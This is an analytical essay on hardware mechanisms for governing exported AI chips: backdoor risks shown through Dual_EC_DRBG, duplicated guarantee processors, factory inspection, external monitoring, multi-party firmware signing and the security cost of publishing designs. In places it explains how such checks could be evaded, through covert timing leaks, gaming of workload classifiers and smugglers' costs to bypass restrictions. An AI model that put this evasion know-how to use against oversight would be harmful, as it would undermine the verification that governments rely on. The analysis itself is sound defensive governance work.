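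The standard specifies two points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together and therefore multiplied by whole numbers. At each step the generator takes a secret number *r* and calculates the points *rP* and *rQ*. It outputs most of the digits of *rQ*'s first coordinate and uses *rP* to produce the next secret number. No known method lets an ordinary computer work back from *rQ* to *r*. But suppose that whoever chose the points made *P* = *eQ* and kept the number *e*. Then

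*e*(*rQ*) = *r*(*eQ*) = *rP*,

so that person can turn one output into the next secret number and predict everything that follows. The generator withholds only 16 binary digits of the coordinate, which leaves at most 65,536 possibilities to try.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained this publicly in 2007. They could not tell whether anybody had *e*, because calculating it from *P* and *Q* is as hard as finding *r*, and the standard did not explain where *Q* came from. NIST dropped the method only in 2014, after press reports based on Snowden's documents. For eight years experts could read the whole design, and for most of that time they knew exactly how a backdoor would work, but they could not determine whether there was one.

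Others could also exploit the weakness. In 2015 Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewall software, and researchers found that the intruder had replaced the software's *Q* with a different point.

The designers could have prevented the suspicion by calculating *Q* from a well-known phrase with a published formula. Anyone could then have repeated the calculation, and nobody would have known *e*. Unexplained choices can also be innocent. Aarne and Petrie mention similar suspicions about the DES cipher, whose tables the NSA had helped to revise in the 1970s. About twenty years later, one of its IBM designers revealed that the tables protected against a method of attack that outside researchers had not discovered when the cipher was designed. An importing state shown an unexplained number in a governance processor could not tell whether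 it hid a backdoor or protected against an attack.

### Three routes to a trusted design

Reviewing an existing design is the quickest of the routes Aarne and Petrie compare. Most commercial security chips are poor candidates because their makers design against attackers less capable than governments, hurry to release them, and often tie them closely to the rest of a proprietary product. Open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra avoid much of this. Reviewers would still have to ask the designers to justify each choice years after making it, and a dishonest designer could plausibly claim to have forgotten the reason.

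Engineers from both sides could instead design the device together and record a reason for every choice. Anyone who proposed an unexplained *Q* would have to justify it before it went into the design. This is slower, and the exporting state would have to let its engineers work with foreign ones, which the 2023 American proposal on RISC-V would have restricted. Aarne and Petrie consider joint design most useful for the enclosure, because physical protection is a less mature science than cryptography and there is no mathematical proof that it works. For firmware and the processor's logic, where such proofs are possible, they think a review of existing designs may be enough. This division makes sense because it reserves the slower method for the part where a review would provide the least assurance.

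States that can't work together could duplicate components. Each bloc would build its own guarantee processor to a common specification, and the device would act only when the two processors agreed. Aarne and Petrie suggest this duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 to 10 per cent of the system's price.

They also consider having each bloc make the enclosures for the other's chips, which gives both a reason to build them well. They reject this arrangement for guarantee processors, because one bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing function and use it to restrict the other's chips. An ordinary export sale has the same problem, since companies from the exporting state's side design the governance hardware for the importing state's chips.

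Petrie and Aarne also suggest making sabotage in the factory harder by running the logic on an FPGA, a chip with a regular grid of circuits that the user configures after delivery. A saboteur would not know which part of the grid would later handle the keys, and inspectors might more easily spot an irregularity in a repeating pattern.

### Two processors that have to agree

Suppose blocs A and B each supply a guarantee processor for a chip in B's data centre, and a small comparison circuit releases a message only if both processors produce it. If A has hidden an implant in its processor, the implant cannot issue a false claim about what the chip has done, or simply send B's secrets to A, because B's processor would not produce the same message.

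It can still leak data slowly by delaying some messages by a millionth of a second and not others. Each message's timing can then encode one bit, so a 256-bit key would leak in 256 messages. The comparison circuit should therefore release messages only at fixed times.

Sabotage is harder to prevent. In Aarne and Petrie's version, the device locks when the processors' outputs differ, so an implant in one processor can stop the chip at any time by producing a wrong output. They acknowledge that adding processors may increase this risk. They suggest using three and accepting any output that two of them agree on, but if bloc A supplied two of the three, it could outvote bloc B. The third would have to come from a country that both blocs trust.

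Duplication also does not protect against a weakness in the common specification. If the specification called for Dual_EC_DRBG, both processors would follow it and their outputs would match, but whoever held *e* could predict them. Even a sound specification has to give both processors the same random numbers, because if two honest processors each generated their own, their outputs would not match. Each processor could commit to a number before seeing the other's, and both could then use the sum, which is unpredictable as long as at least one of the numbers is.

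If A and B collude, their processors can output the same false claim or the same stolen data, and the comparison circuit will let it through. Other countries could therefore trust the device only if they trusted the blocs not to collude. India might reasonably assume that the United States and China would not. It would gain much less assurance from two processors made by different American companies, because the US government could pressure both.

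Both blocs must also trust the enclosure, because anyone who reached the single comparison circuit inside it could wire one processor directly to the outside world. Aarne and Petrie propose putting one enclosure inside another, each made by a different bloc, so that an attacker would have to defeat both. This protects the circuit better, but if both enclosures can destroy the chip when someone tampers with them, each bloc has another place to hide a trigger.

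### Oversight at the factory

Factories must also make the agreed design without altering it. Aarne and Petrie would have an international body oversee the factories, with cameras throughout and at least one inspector from each major bloc on site at all times. The manufacturing machines would be locked to the approved design, and an inspector would have to authorise making anything else. Employers would check staff for links to intelligence agencies.

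Laboratories other than the manufacturer's would test every guarantee processor, with chips assigned to them at random. The body would take about one finished device in a thousand for closer study. Its engineers would feed these devices unexpected inputs, attack the enclosures to see whether they disabled themselves, and image some of the chips. Outside researchers could obtain randomly chosen devices to attack, and intelligence agencies would earn rewards for corrupting the production process in authorised tests.

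Finished devices would then go to buyers at random. This helps against targeted espionage, which sampling alone detects poorly. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 devices, 2,000 of them for one country, and a saboteur wants about ten of those to be altered. If the saboteur can steer devices to that country, altering ten is enough, and a one-in-a-thousand sample has about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one of them. With random assignment, the saboteur has to alter about 500, and the chance rises to 39 per cent. Random assignment does not help against someone who intercepts a crate after devices are assigned, so Aarne and Petrie also want packaging that shows tampering.

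If the guarantee processor were part of the AI chip, foreign inspectors would need to be stationed at TSMC's most advanced production lines, and Taiwan and the United States seem very unlikely to admit Chinese officials there. A separate processor could come from an older factory in a neutral country, although inspectors would also have to watch the workshop that seals it in with the AI chip. A single importing state could hardly demand the whole programme, but it could reasonably ask for random assignment, which would cost the manufacturer very little.

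### Monitoring devices outside the chip

In a RAND paper, Baker and colleagues describe checking AI chips with separate devices attached to the servers. Some of these devices would tap the network traffic, and Baker and colleagues count flexHEG among them. Others would only take physical measurements, such as how much power the chips draw.

The owner declares what its chips have been doing, and the checking party reruns randomly chosen pieces of that work on its own computers to see whether the results match. It then uses the power readings to see whether the declared jobs account for all the chips' activity. If those jobs account for only 60 per cent of the electricity the chips used, the owner has to explain the rest.

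Baker and colleagues explain that the most demanding hardware checks are necessary when the inspected party operates equipment from a supplier the inspecting party does not trust. An inspecting party that buys sensors from its own trusted supplier has little need to search them for implants that would falsify the readings, but it must still guard against tampering after installation.

The data centre's owner worries instead that the supplier may have added a way to spy. The owner can guard against this without finding the implant, by keeping the sensor off the internet and limiting how much data leaves it. A sensor that only measures power also cannot stop a chip. Each side then has to rule out only the implants that could harm it.

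Baker and colleagues would apply the same principle to the computers that analyse the readings. The checking party would supply and secure these computers, while the owner would control everything that left the room, including radio signals. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly propose combining simple monitoring hardware in data centres with one jointly verified data centre for confidential analysis. They think this could work within a few years if states made a serious effort.

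In an export sale, the exporting state usually already trusts the company that designed the AI chips, so it gains little from a trusted supplier of sensors. The importing state is the one that mainly benefits, because it gets a device it can isolate instead of a function built into a chip it cannot examine.

External devices are less precise, however. The links between AI chips carry terabytes of data a second over proprietary connections that are very hard to tap. Links between servers are slower and easier to reach but reveal less. Recording everything from a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so the devices would have to take samples. Close monitoring might also require millions of sensors. Smugglers will not install them, so sensors can confirm what happens in declared data centres but can't find missing chips, which are the exporting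 state's main concern.

### Who signs the updates

Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept an update if at least *k* of *n* authorised parties have signed it. A state can block an update on its own only if it holds more than *n* − *k* of the signatures. With five signers and a requirement of three, an exporting state and two of its allies could pass any update over the importing state's objection, which would effectively give the exporting state sole control.

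Updates can also change the list of signers. Dalrymple likes this because one country could start the scheme alone and admit others later without replacing any hardware. An importing state has more reason to be wary, because if it buys chips on the promise of joining the list later, the exporting state decides whether to add it. A state already on the list can also be removed unless the device requires that state's signature to change the list.

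While advanced chips are scarce, an exporting state has little need to give up sole control by offering the importing state a veto. Aarne and Petrie mostly have in mind major powers that all accept the device on their own chips, so each gains a check on its rivals in return for accepting one itself. They suggest that smaller states might share a single signature. In an export arrangement, however, only the importing state accepts checks on its chips, and the exporting state may suspect the government asking for a veto of tolerating smugglers.

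The exporting state might still share control over part of the firmware. If it only wants to know where the chips are, it would lose little by letting the buyer veto code that reads the buyer's data, but it would lose much more by letting the buyer veto shutdowns. In either case, it could still refuse to sell the next generation of chips, so sharing control of the current one is a smaller sacrifice than it first appears.

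### An importer's veto, worked through

Suppose an importing state buys 50,000 accelerators whose guarantee processors accept new firmware only if both governments have signed it. Version 7 reports each chip's location weekly and expires after 90 days. On day 30, the exporting state proposes version 8, which fixes a flaw in the location check and reports how many chips are working together. The importing state's engineers rebuild the code, find the new reporting function, and advise their government not to sign.

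What happens on day 90 depends on who may extend the life of version 7.

| Who may extend version 7 | If the importing state refuses version 8 | If the exporting state refuses to sign anything |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments together | Chips stop unless the exporting state agrees to extend | Chips stop |
| Either government alone | Chips keep running, with the flaw | Chips keep running |
| Any two of the governments and a third party | The third party can keep the chips running | The third party can keep the chips running |

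If both governments must agree to an extension, the importing state's veto is nearly useless, because refusing the new report puts its own data centres at risk while the exporting state loses nothing by waiting. If either government can extend alone, the importing state can keep version 7 indefinitely, and the exporting state can't fix the location check without permission from a government whose companies may benefit from the flaw.

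A third signer breaks the deadlock, and Aarne and Petrie let a majority of signers extend the firmware's validity in their basic design. They warn that any two of three signers could threaten to let the firmware expire to extract concessions from the other. The importing state would therefore want a say in choosing the third signer.

The two governments could avoid much of the dispute by agreeing in advance that repairs and new functions must come in separate updates. The importing state would then sign the repair and reject the new report. They could also let either government extend a version without the other's consent, but only twice, which would give them 180 more days to negotiate. A permanent fallback could also let small groups of chips keep working after the firmware expires. Petrie and Aarne point out that if the fallback had a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the users'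 cooperation.

A buyer with a veto over firmware could still lose the use of its chips when an operating licence expires, because the exporting state might control the licence with a different key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a device could accept a licence from any one of several major states, so it would stop only if all of them refused. If the importing state is one of them, it can always license its own devices, and the exporting state can no longer shut them down. If the licensing states are only the exporting state and its allies, the buyer has some protection against a sudden decision by one state but not against a joint decision.

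Both governments could do without expiry dates for a location check. The owner would choose when to install updates, and each signed report would include the version the chip was running. If an importer kept running a flawed version, the exporting state could withhold the next export licence. Petrie and colleagues similarly think that a device that only produces claims, with no forced updates, is probably the best way to preserve the spirit of Dalrymple's idea. Such a device gives the exporting state less power than an off-switch would, but enough for the diversion checks in the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act.

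## The security cost of publishing a design

An importing state that helps to approve a governance processor's firmware must be able to read it. If the exporting state publishes the design for that purpose, smugglers can read it too. Premise 4 of the argument for openness is that publishing the design does not defeat the feature's purpose. There are three reasons to doubt this premise.

Publishing a chip's design creates three risks. The chip's owner may learn how to bypass the governance feature, which would harm the exporting state. Outside attackers may find flaws that let them break into the chips, which would harm everyone who uses them, including the importing state. Rivals may copy the designer's commercial secrets. A company that refuses to publish may cite "security" for any of these risks, but secrecy is much better at preventing some of them than others.

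### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long argued that a good security design can be public. *Increased security through open source* (2008) quotes the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy and "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". The modern version, which *Threshold-based Obfuscated Keys with Quantifiable Security against Invasive Readout* (2017) adopts, is that a system should stay secure when its opponents know everything about it except the key. Any of the many people who work on a design can leak it, and replacing it takes years, whereas a key is a short number that its users can change in minutes.

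Designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle may still keep their work secret as an extra obstacle. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) explains that Kerckhoffs's warning is about designs that use secrecy as their main protection, not those that use it as one measure among many.

Timed location checks depend very little on keeping the design secret. An owner who has read all the code still lacks the private key and cannot send a signal faster than light. It is equally safe to publish how the signatures on expiring licences work.

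A check's design can be published even if the check has to be unpredictable. Petrie and Aarne describe guarantee processors that save effort by authenticating only some of the data blocks they exchange, using a shared secret number to choose which ones. If they check one block in 100, someone who alters 300 blocks has about a 5 per cent chance of escaping notice. Reading the source code does not improve those odds, because the choice of blocks depends on the secret number, which is in effect a key.

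Workload attestation code is harder to publish safely when it classifies jobs by their patterns. An owner who knows the classification rules could adjust a forbidden job until it passed, without stealing any key. Keeping the rules secret would slow this down, although a patient owner could learn much about them by trial and error. An importing state would also particularly want to read this code, because it monitors the customer's work.

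### Where the principle stops applying

Kerckhoffs had in mind two friendly parties whose enemy might capture the cipher machine but not the key. The possible opponent of a governance feature buys the chip with the key inside and can study it in private for years. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that an open design therefore needs physical protection for the key it contains. Film and music companies have a similar problem with copy protection, since their customers own the players that enforce it, and *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* mentions copy protection as a field where secrecy is still common.

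Physical defences usually have no key that the designer can change after a leak. Someone who learns how one enclosure detects tampering may be able to use that knowledge against every enclosure of the same model. Petrie and Aarne think hardware security favours attackers more than cryptography does, and that this is probably why IBM and Private Machines, which make the four top-rated devices, say so little about their physical defences. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, although researchers did break an older IBM one. This is only weak evidence that secrecy works, because we don't know how many capable attackers have tried, and any who succeeded might not have announced it.

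Designers can bring an enclosure closer to Kerckhoffs's principle by having the device calculate its key from the wire mesh in the enclosure's walls. The device would measure tiny electrical differences in the mesh, which vary from one enclosure to the next. Breaking the mesh would change the measurements and destroy the key. The designers could publish the method because the secret is in each mesh's accidental variations. Petrie and Aarne note that calculating the key can take seconds, too slow to stop some attacks, so the enclosure might still need sensors that react faster.

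Secrecy is therefore most useful for the enclosure, which is also the part that most needs outside review. If engineers from the two governments designed it together, as Aarne and Petrie propose, they could keep the details among themselves. That might hide the details from ordinary smugglers, but it would not hide them from an importing government that tolerated smuggling.

### Whom the secrecy would keep out

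Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the procedures for overseeing the factories that make flexHEG devices, and rewarding people who find weaknesses in those procedures. They anticipate the objection that secrecy is wiser for physical security. They reply that the main attackers would be the participating states, which would know the procedures anyway, so publication would mainly add independent scrutiny.

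That argument is convincing for a treaty under which rival states have inspectors in the same factory. It is less convincing for a one-sided export control, because the importing state may have had no part in designing the chip and the exporting state also wants to stop smugglers. A trading company that moves servers through a warehouse has no intelligence agency and did not attend the design meetings, so publication could give it useful knowledge.

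Publishing a design could let smugglers break even on fewer chips. As a rough illustration, suppose they can sell an unrestricted chip for $5,000 more than a restricted one, and removing the restriction costs $1,000 a chip once someone knows how. If developing the method costs $2 million while the design is secret, they break even at 500 chips. If publication cuts that cost to $500,000, they break even at 125.

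These figures are invented, but both results are far below even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggling. If removing the restriction instead cost $6,000 per chip, smugglers would lose money however many chips they had, even with a published design. An exporting state therefore gains more from raising the cost of attacking each chip than from raising the cost of developing the first attack.

Firmware flaws are especially dangerous because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, a state that found one might exploit it across all its chips, whereas physical attacks take time and equipment for each chip. They also expect some companies evading domestic rules to buy information about flaws. Smugglers could do the same, so keeping the design secret would protect the feature only until someone more capable found a flaw and offered to sell them the details.

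Secrecy can still delay attacks, which is valuable because AI chips go out of date quickly. An attack that takes two years to develop would unlock chips that were no longer among the best. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get round both built-in features and attached monitoring devices until research advances substantially. While defences are that immature, an exporting state has some reason to keep their physical details from casual readers, but less reason to keep them from a large rival power that can buy the chips and hire specialists to study them.

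### Flaws that nobody can patch

Outsiders who find a flaw might use it to steal a model or sabotage a data centre, which would harm the importing state too. Engineers can make mistakes when implementing even a sound published design. *Increased security through open source* observes that a design and its implementation were almost the same thing in Kerckhoffs's day, but modern systems are so complex that it is unclear whether his principle also covers the source code.

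Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, tested openness on the RP2350, a controller chip that costs about a dollar. It published the code in the chip's permanent memory and offered a prize, eventually $20,000, for extracting a secret from it, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). The company wanted to find weaknesses before customers widely used the chip in secure products, as it explains in *Security through transparency*. Four entrants succeeded, and a team the company had hired found another flaw.

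Three of the flaws were in the permanent start-up code, so the company could fix them only by making a new version of the chip. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* announced that version about a year after the launch. The company withdrew the remaining old chips from sale, but it had already sold more than half a million boards. The new version still has a weakness in the memory that stores secrets, and the company promised advice on how to store them more safely.

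Openness helped later customers, who got a better chip, but earlier customers now own chips with flaws that anyone can read about. Every winning attack in the contest required physical access. That is reassuring for a company that keeps its devices locked up, but not for an exporting state, because the owner of an exported AI chip always has physical access to it. Replacing a governance processor would also cost far more than a dollar if it were sealed in with an accelerator.

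In a comment below the results, Eben Upton, Raspberry Pi's chief executive, accepted that the best strategy may change as more devices with serious flaws come into use. Designers should therefore publish permanent code and circuits before mass production, while they can still correct what reviewers find. Publishing them soon afterwards gives attackers the same information when it is too late to change the chips.

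Closed chips have permanent flaws too. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2021) reported a complete break of the encryption that protects the configuration of a widely used family of FPGAs, which are chips that users configure after delivery. The American manufacturer, Xilinx, had not published the chips' source design, and no patch could fix the flaw. The paper suggested open hardware such as OpenTitan as an option for a redesign, but for products already in use it recommended concealment as one way to make attacks harder. Petrie and Aarne consider an FPGA as one option for the guarantee processor. If one were used, buyers would have to ask about flaws in the FPGA itself as well as in the published configuration.

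People are finding more such flaws. Chen, Muttathil and colleagues (2026), in *Focus Session: Advanced Hybrid Hardware Fuzzing*, cite an American database that recorded 3 new hardware vulnerabilities in 2012 and 814 in 2024. They add that manufacturers cannot patch most hardware flaws after fabrication. Much of the increase may come from more people looking for flaws and recording them, but the owners of the affected chips are still left with vulnerable hardware.

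### AI and the search for flaws

AI has made searching for flaws much easier, at least in software. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had a slightly lower count, about twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the growth to AI-assisted searching.

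Attackers have so far exploited only a small share of the flaws AI finds. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck puts the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit at a steady 1.4 per cent, and that a VulnCheck researcher said in July that AI was helping research more than exploitation. But if that share stays the same while the number of flaws doubles, the number exploited also doubles. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers, who count more narrowly, found 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

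Software maintainers are not fixing flaws as fast as they receive reports of them. The AI company Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of the flaws its models find, mostly in open-source software. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 findings to the software's maintainers, who had acknowledged 3,635 and fixed 629, or 12 per cent. Some of the reports were wrong or repeated others. In an earlier count of the detailed entries, VulnCheck found only 202 marked as fixed and a larger number withdrawn or duplicated, which made it doubt Anthropic's claimed accuracy. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company has since removed many duplicates from its totals. The figures still exaggerate the number of real flaws waiting for repair, but maintainers have to spend time on the false reports too.

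Fixes to governance firmware could take longer to reach chips if two governments must sign every update, because both would have to examine each fix first. Attackers could read the published fix while the governments were still deciding. The signers could avoid this by examining urgent fixes in private and publishing the source when owners receive the update.

Readable source code helps attackers as well as defenders find flaws, because it has meaningful names and comments and anyone can test changes to it. But AI weakens the protection that a closed binary once had. Nvidia's main GPU firmware contains roughly ten million instructions, which would take an engineer months to read. If a language model needed ten tokens (the fragments of text that AI companies charge for) per instruction, at $5 per million tokens, it could process the file once for about $500. The tedium of reading a binary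 therefore no longer keeps people out, although finding a flaw would take much more work than one reading.

Updates to closed software also give attackers clues, because the company has to deliver them to customers even if it never publishes its source. Greig reports that Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare product versions and patches than to search for entirely new flaws.

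Companies with closed products can also use AI to search their own source code for flaws. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. With an open design, however, an importing state can run the search itself, using models and experts it chooses, instead of relying on the manufacturer's account of the results.

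AI could be most useful to defenders before a chip reaches the factory. Engineers already test simulated processors by "fuzzing", which means running many automatically varied programs and comparing the results with what a correct processor would do. Random variation tends to stop finding new behaviour after a while, so the newer tools that Chen and colleagues review use mathematical analysis to steer the tests towards untested parts of the design. Many of these tools need full access to the processor's internal signals, so outsiders cannot use them on a closed design. Researchers routinely test them on open designs, including OpenTitan.

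Language models can do some of the planning. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated workflow that examined one module of NVDLA, a small AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. The workflow identified what needed protection, proposed a possible weakness and wrote tests for it. In simulation, the module forwarded 30 of 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission, and the remaining request used an address with no destination. The missing check may be harmless in a finished product if another part of the chip screens requests first. Hasan and colleagues stress that engineers must confirm an AI model's findings by simulation or mathematical proof.

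An importing state could run such tools on a governance processor before agreeing to buy it, and ask for corrections while the manufacturer can still make them. After manufacture, attackers gain the advantage, because a chip delivered in 2027 may have to withstand the AI models of 2031 with the same permanent code and circuits. Its designers should therefore make as little of the design permanent as possible. Secrecy would protect the circuits better than the firmware, because attackers can get the firmware as a file but would have to dismantle and image chips to reconstruct the circuits.

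### Commercial secrets

If a chip designer published the complete design of an accelerator, its rivals could copy years of work. Some of those rivals are in the countries that export controls are meant to hold back, so publication would also harm the exporting state. Secrecy protects the design fairly well, since reconstructing the circuits from images of the chip would be slow and expensive even for a government. The designer may also have promised its suppliers not to reveal the circuit blocks they provided.

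The small processor that carries out a governance feature has far less commercial value than the accelerator. Caliptra's founders, for example, give its design away even though they compete with one another. Petrie and Aarne think a dedicated guarantee processor could be open source without revealing trade secrets, because it would be simpler than an accelerator and would not need to be fast. They also suggest that a designer could publish only the block that does this job and keep the rest of the chip closed.

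A buyer would also need to see how the block connects to the rest of the chip, which could reveal some of the accelerator's internal design. A separate guarantee processor on the data path avoids much of this disclosure because it can treat the accelerator as a closed box. However, an owner may find a separate part easier to disconnect than one built into the accelerator, so the exporting state would depend more on the enclosure.

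If a manufacturer refuses to publish a design on the grounds that it contains commercial secrets, the importing state can test that reason by offering to inspect the design in confidence. If the manufacturer accepts, the two can negotiate terms. If it still refuses, the importing state should ask for another reason.

### Degrees of disclosure

Between full publication and complete secrecy, the two states have several options.

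| What the designer discloses | What the importing state gains | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| The whole chip, to everyone | Its own experts and independent researchers can read everything | The designer loses its most valuable secrets |
| The governance part, to everyone | Anyone can check what the feature should do | The rest of the chip could contain a hidden function |
| The whole chip, to reviewers in confidence | Its own experts can study the feature and its connections | Other buyers and the public must trust the reviewers |
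| The design, to everyone after a delay | Proof later of what the maker had committed to | The state runs the chips before it can read the design |

Publishing the governance part offers the best balance for a buyer whose main worry is the new feature. Premise 4 holds reasonably well for the source design and firmware of a small governance processor that relies on keys. Publishing them does little to help an owner escape a well-built timed check, and it lets many more people look for mistakes. The premise is weaker for rules that classify workloads and for the physical details of an enclosure.

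Confidential review suits those weaker cases and the connections between the governance processor and the accelerator. But the importing state should choose the reviewers, since the American government's choice of experts for the Clipper review left room for distrust. Reviewers should also be free to tell their own government everything they find, even if they cannot tell the public.

A state negotiating over an enclosure can combine the two approaches. The buyer has most to fear from the circuit that destroys the chip, so the designer could publish that circuit and let anyone check that it has no remote trigger. Details of the sensors would help smugglers most, so the designer could show them only to the state's engineers. The engineers would still have to confirm on sample devices that nothing but the sensors could set off the circuit.

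Delayed publication works best if the designer commits to the files at the start by publishing a fingerprint of them (a cryptographic hash). Anthropic does this for flaws whose details it is not ready to reveal, so that readers can later check that the details have not changed. A chip maker could likewise publish a fingerprint of its source design on the day of sale and release the files two years later. If the released files matched the fingerprint, the importing state would know that the maker had not removed an embarrassing function from them in the meantime, though it would still have to compare the files with its chips.

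Having to publish a design eventually might deter a manufacturer from adding a backdoor, but it would do less to deter a government that needed access for only a few months. Delaying publication is also poorly suited to permanent flaws, because two-year-old chips would still be in use when attackers received the design. A delay of a few weeks makes more sense for firmware, because it gives owners time to install a repair before the flaw becomes public.
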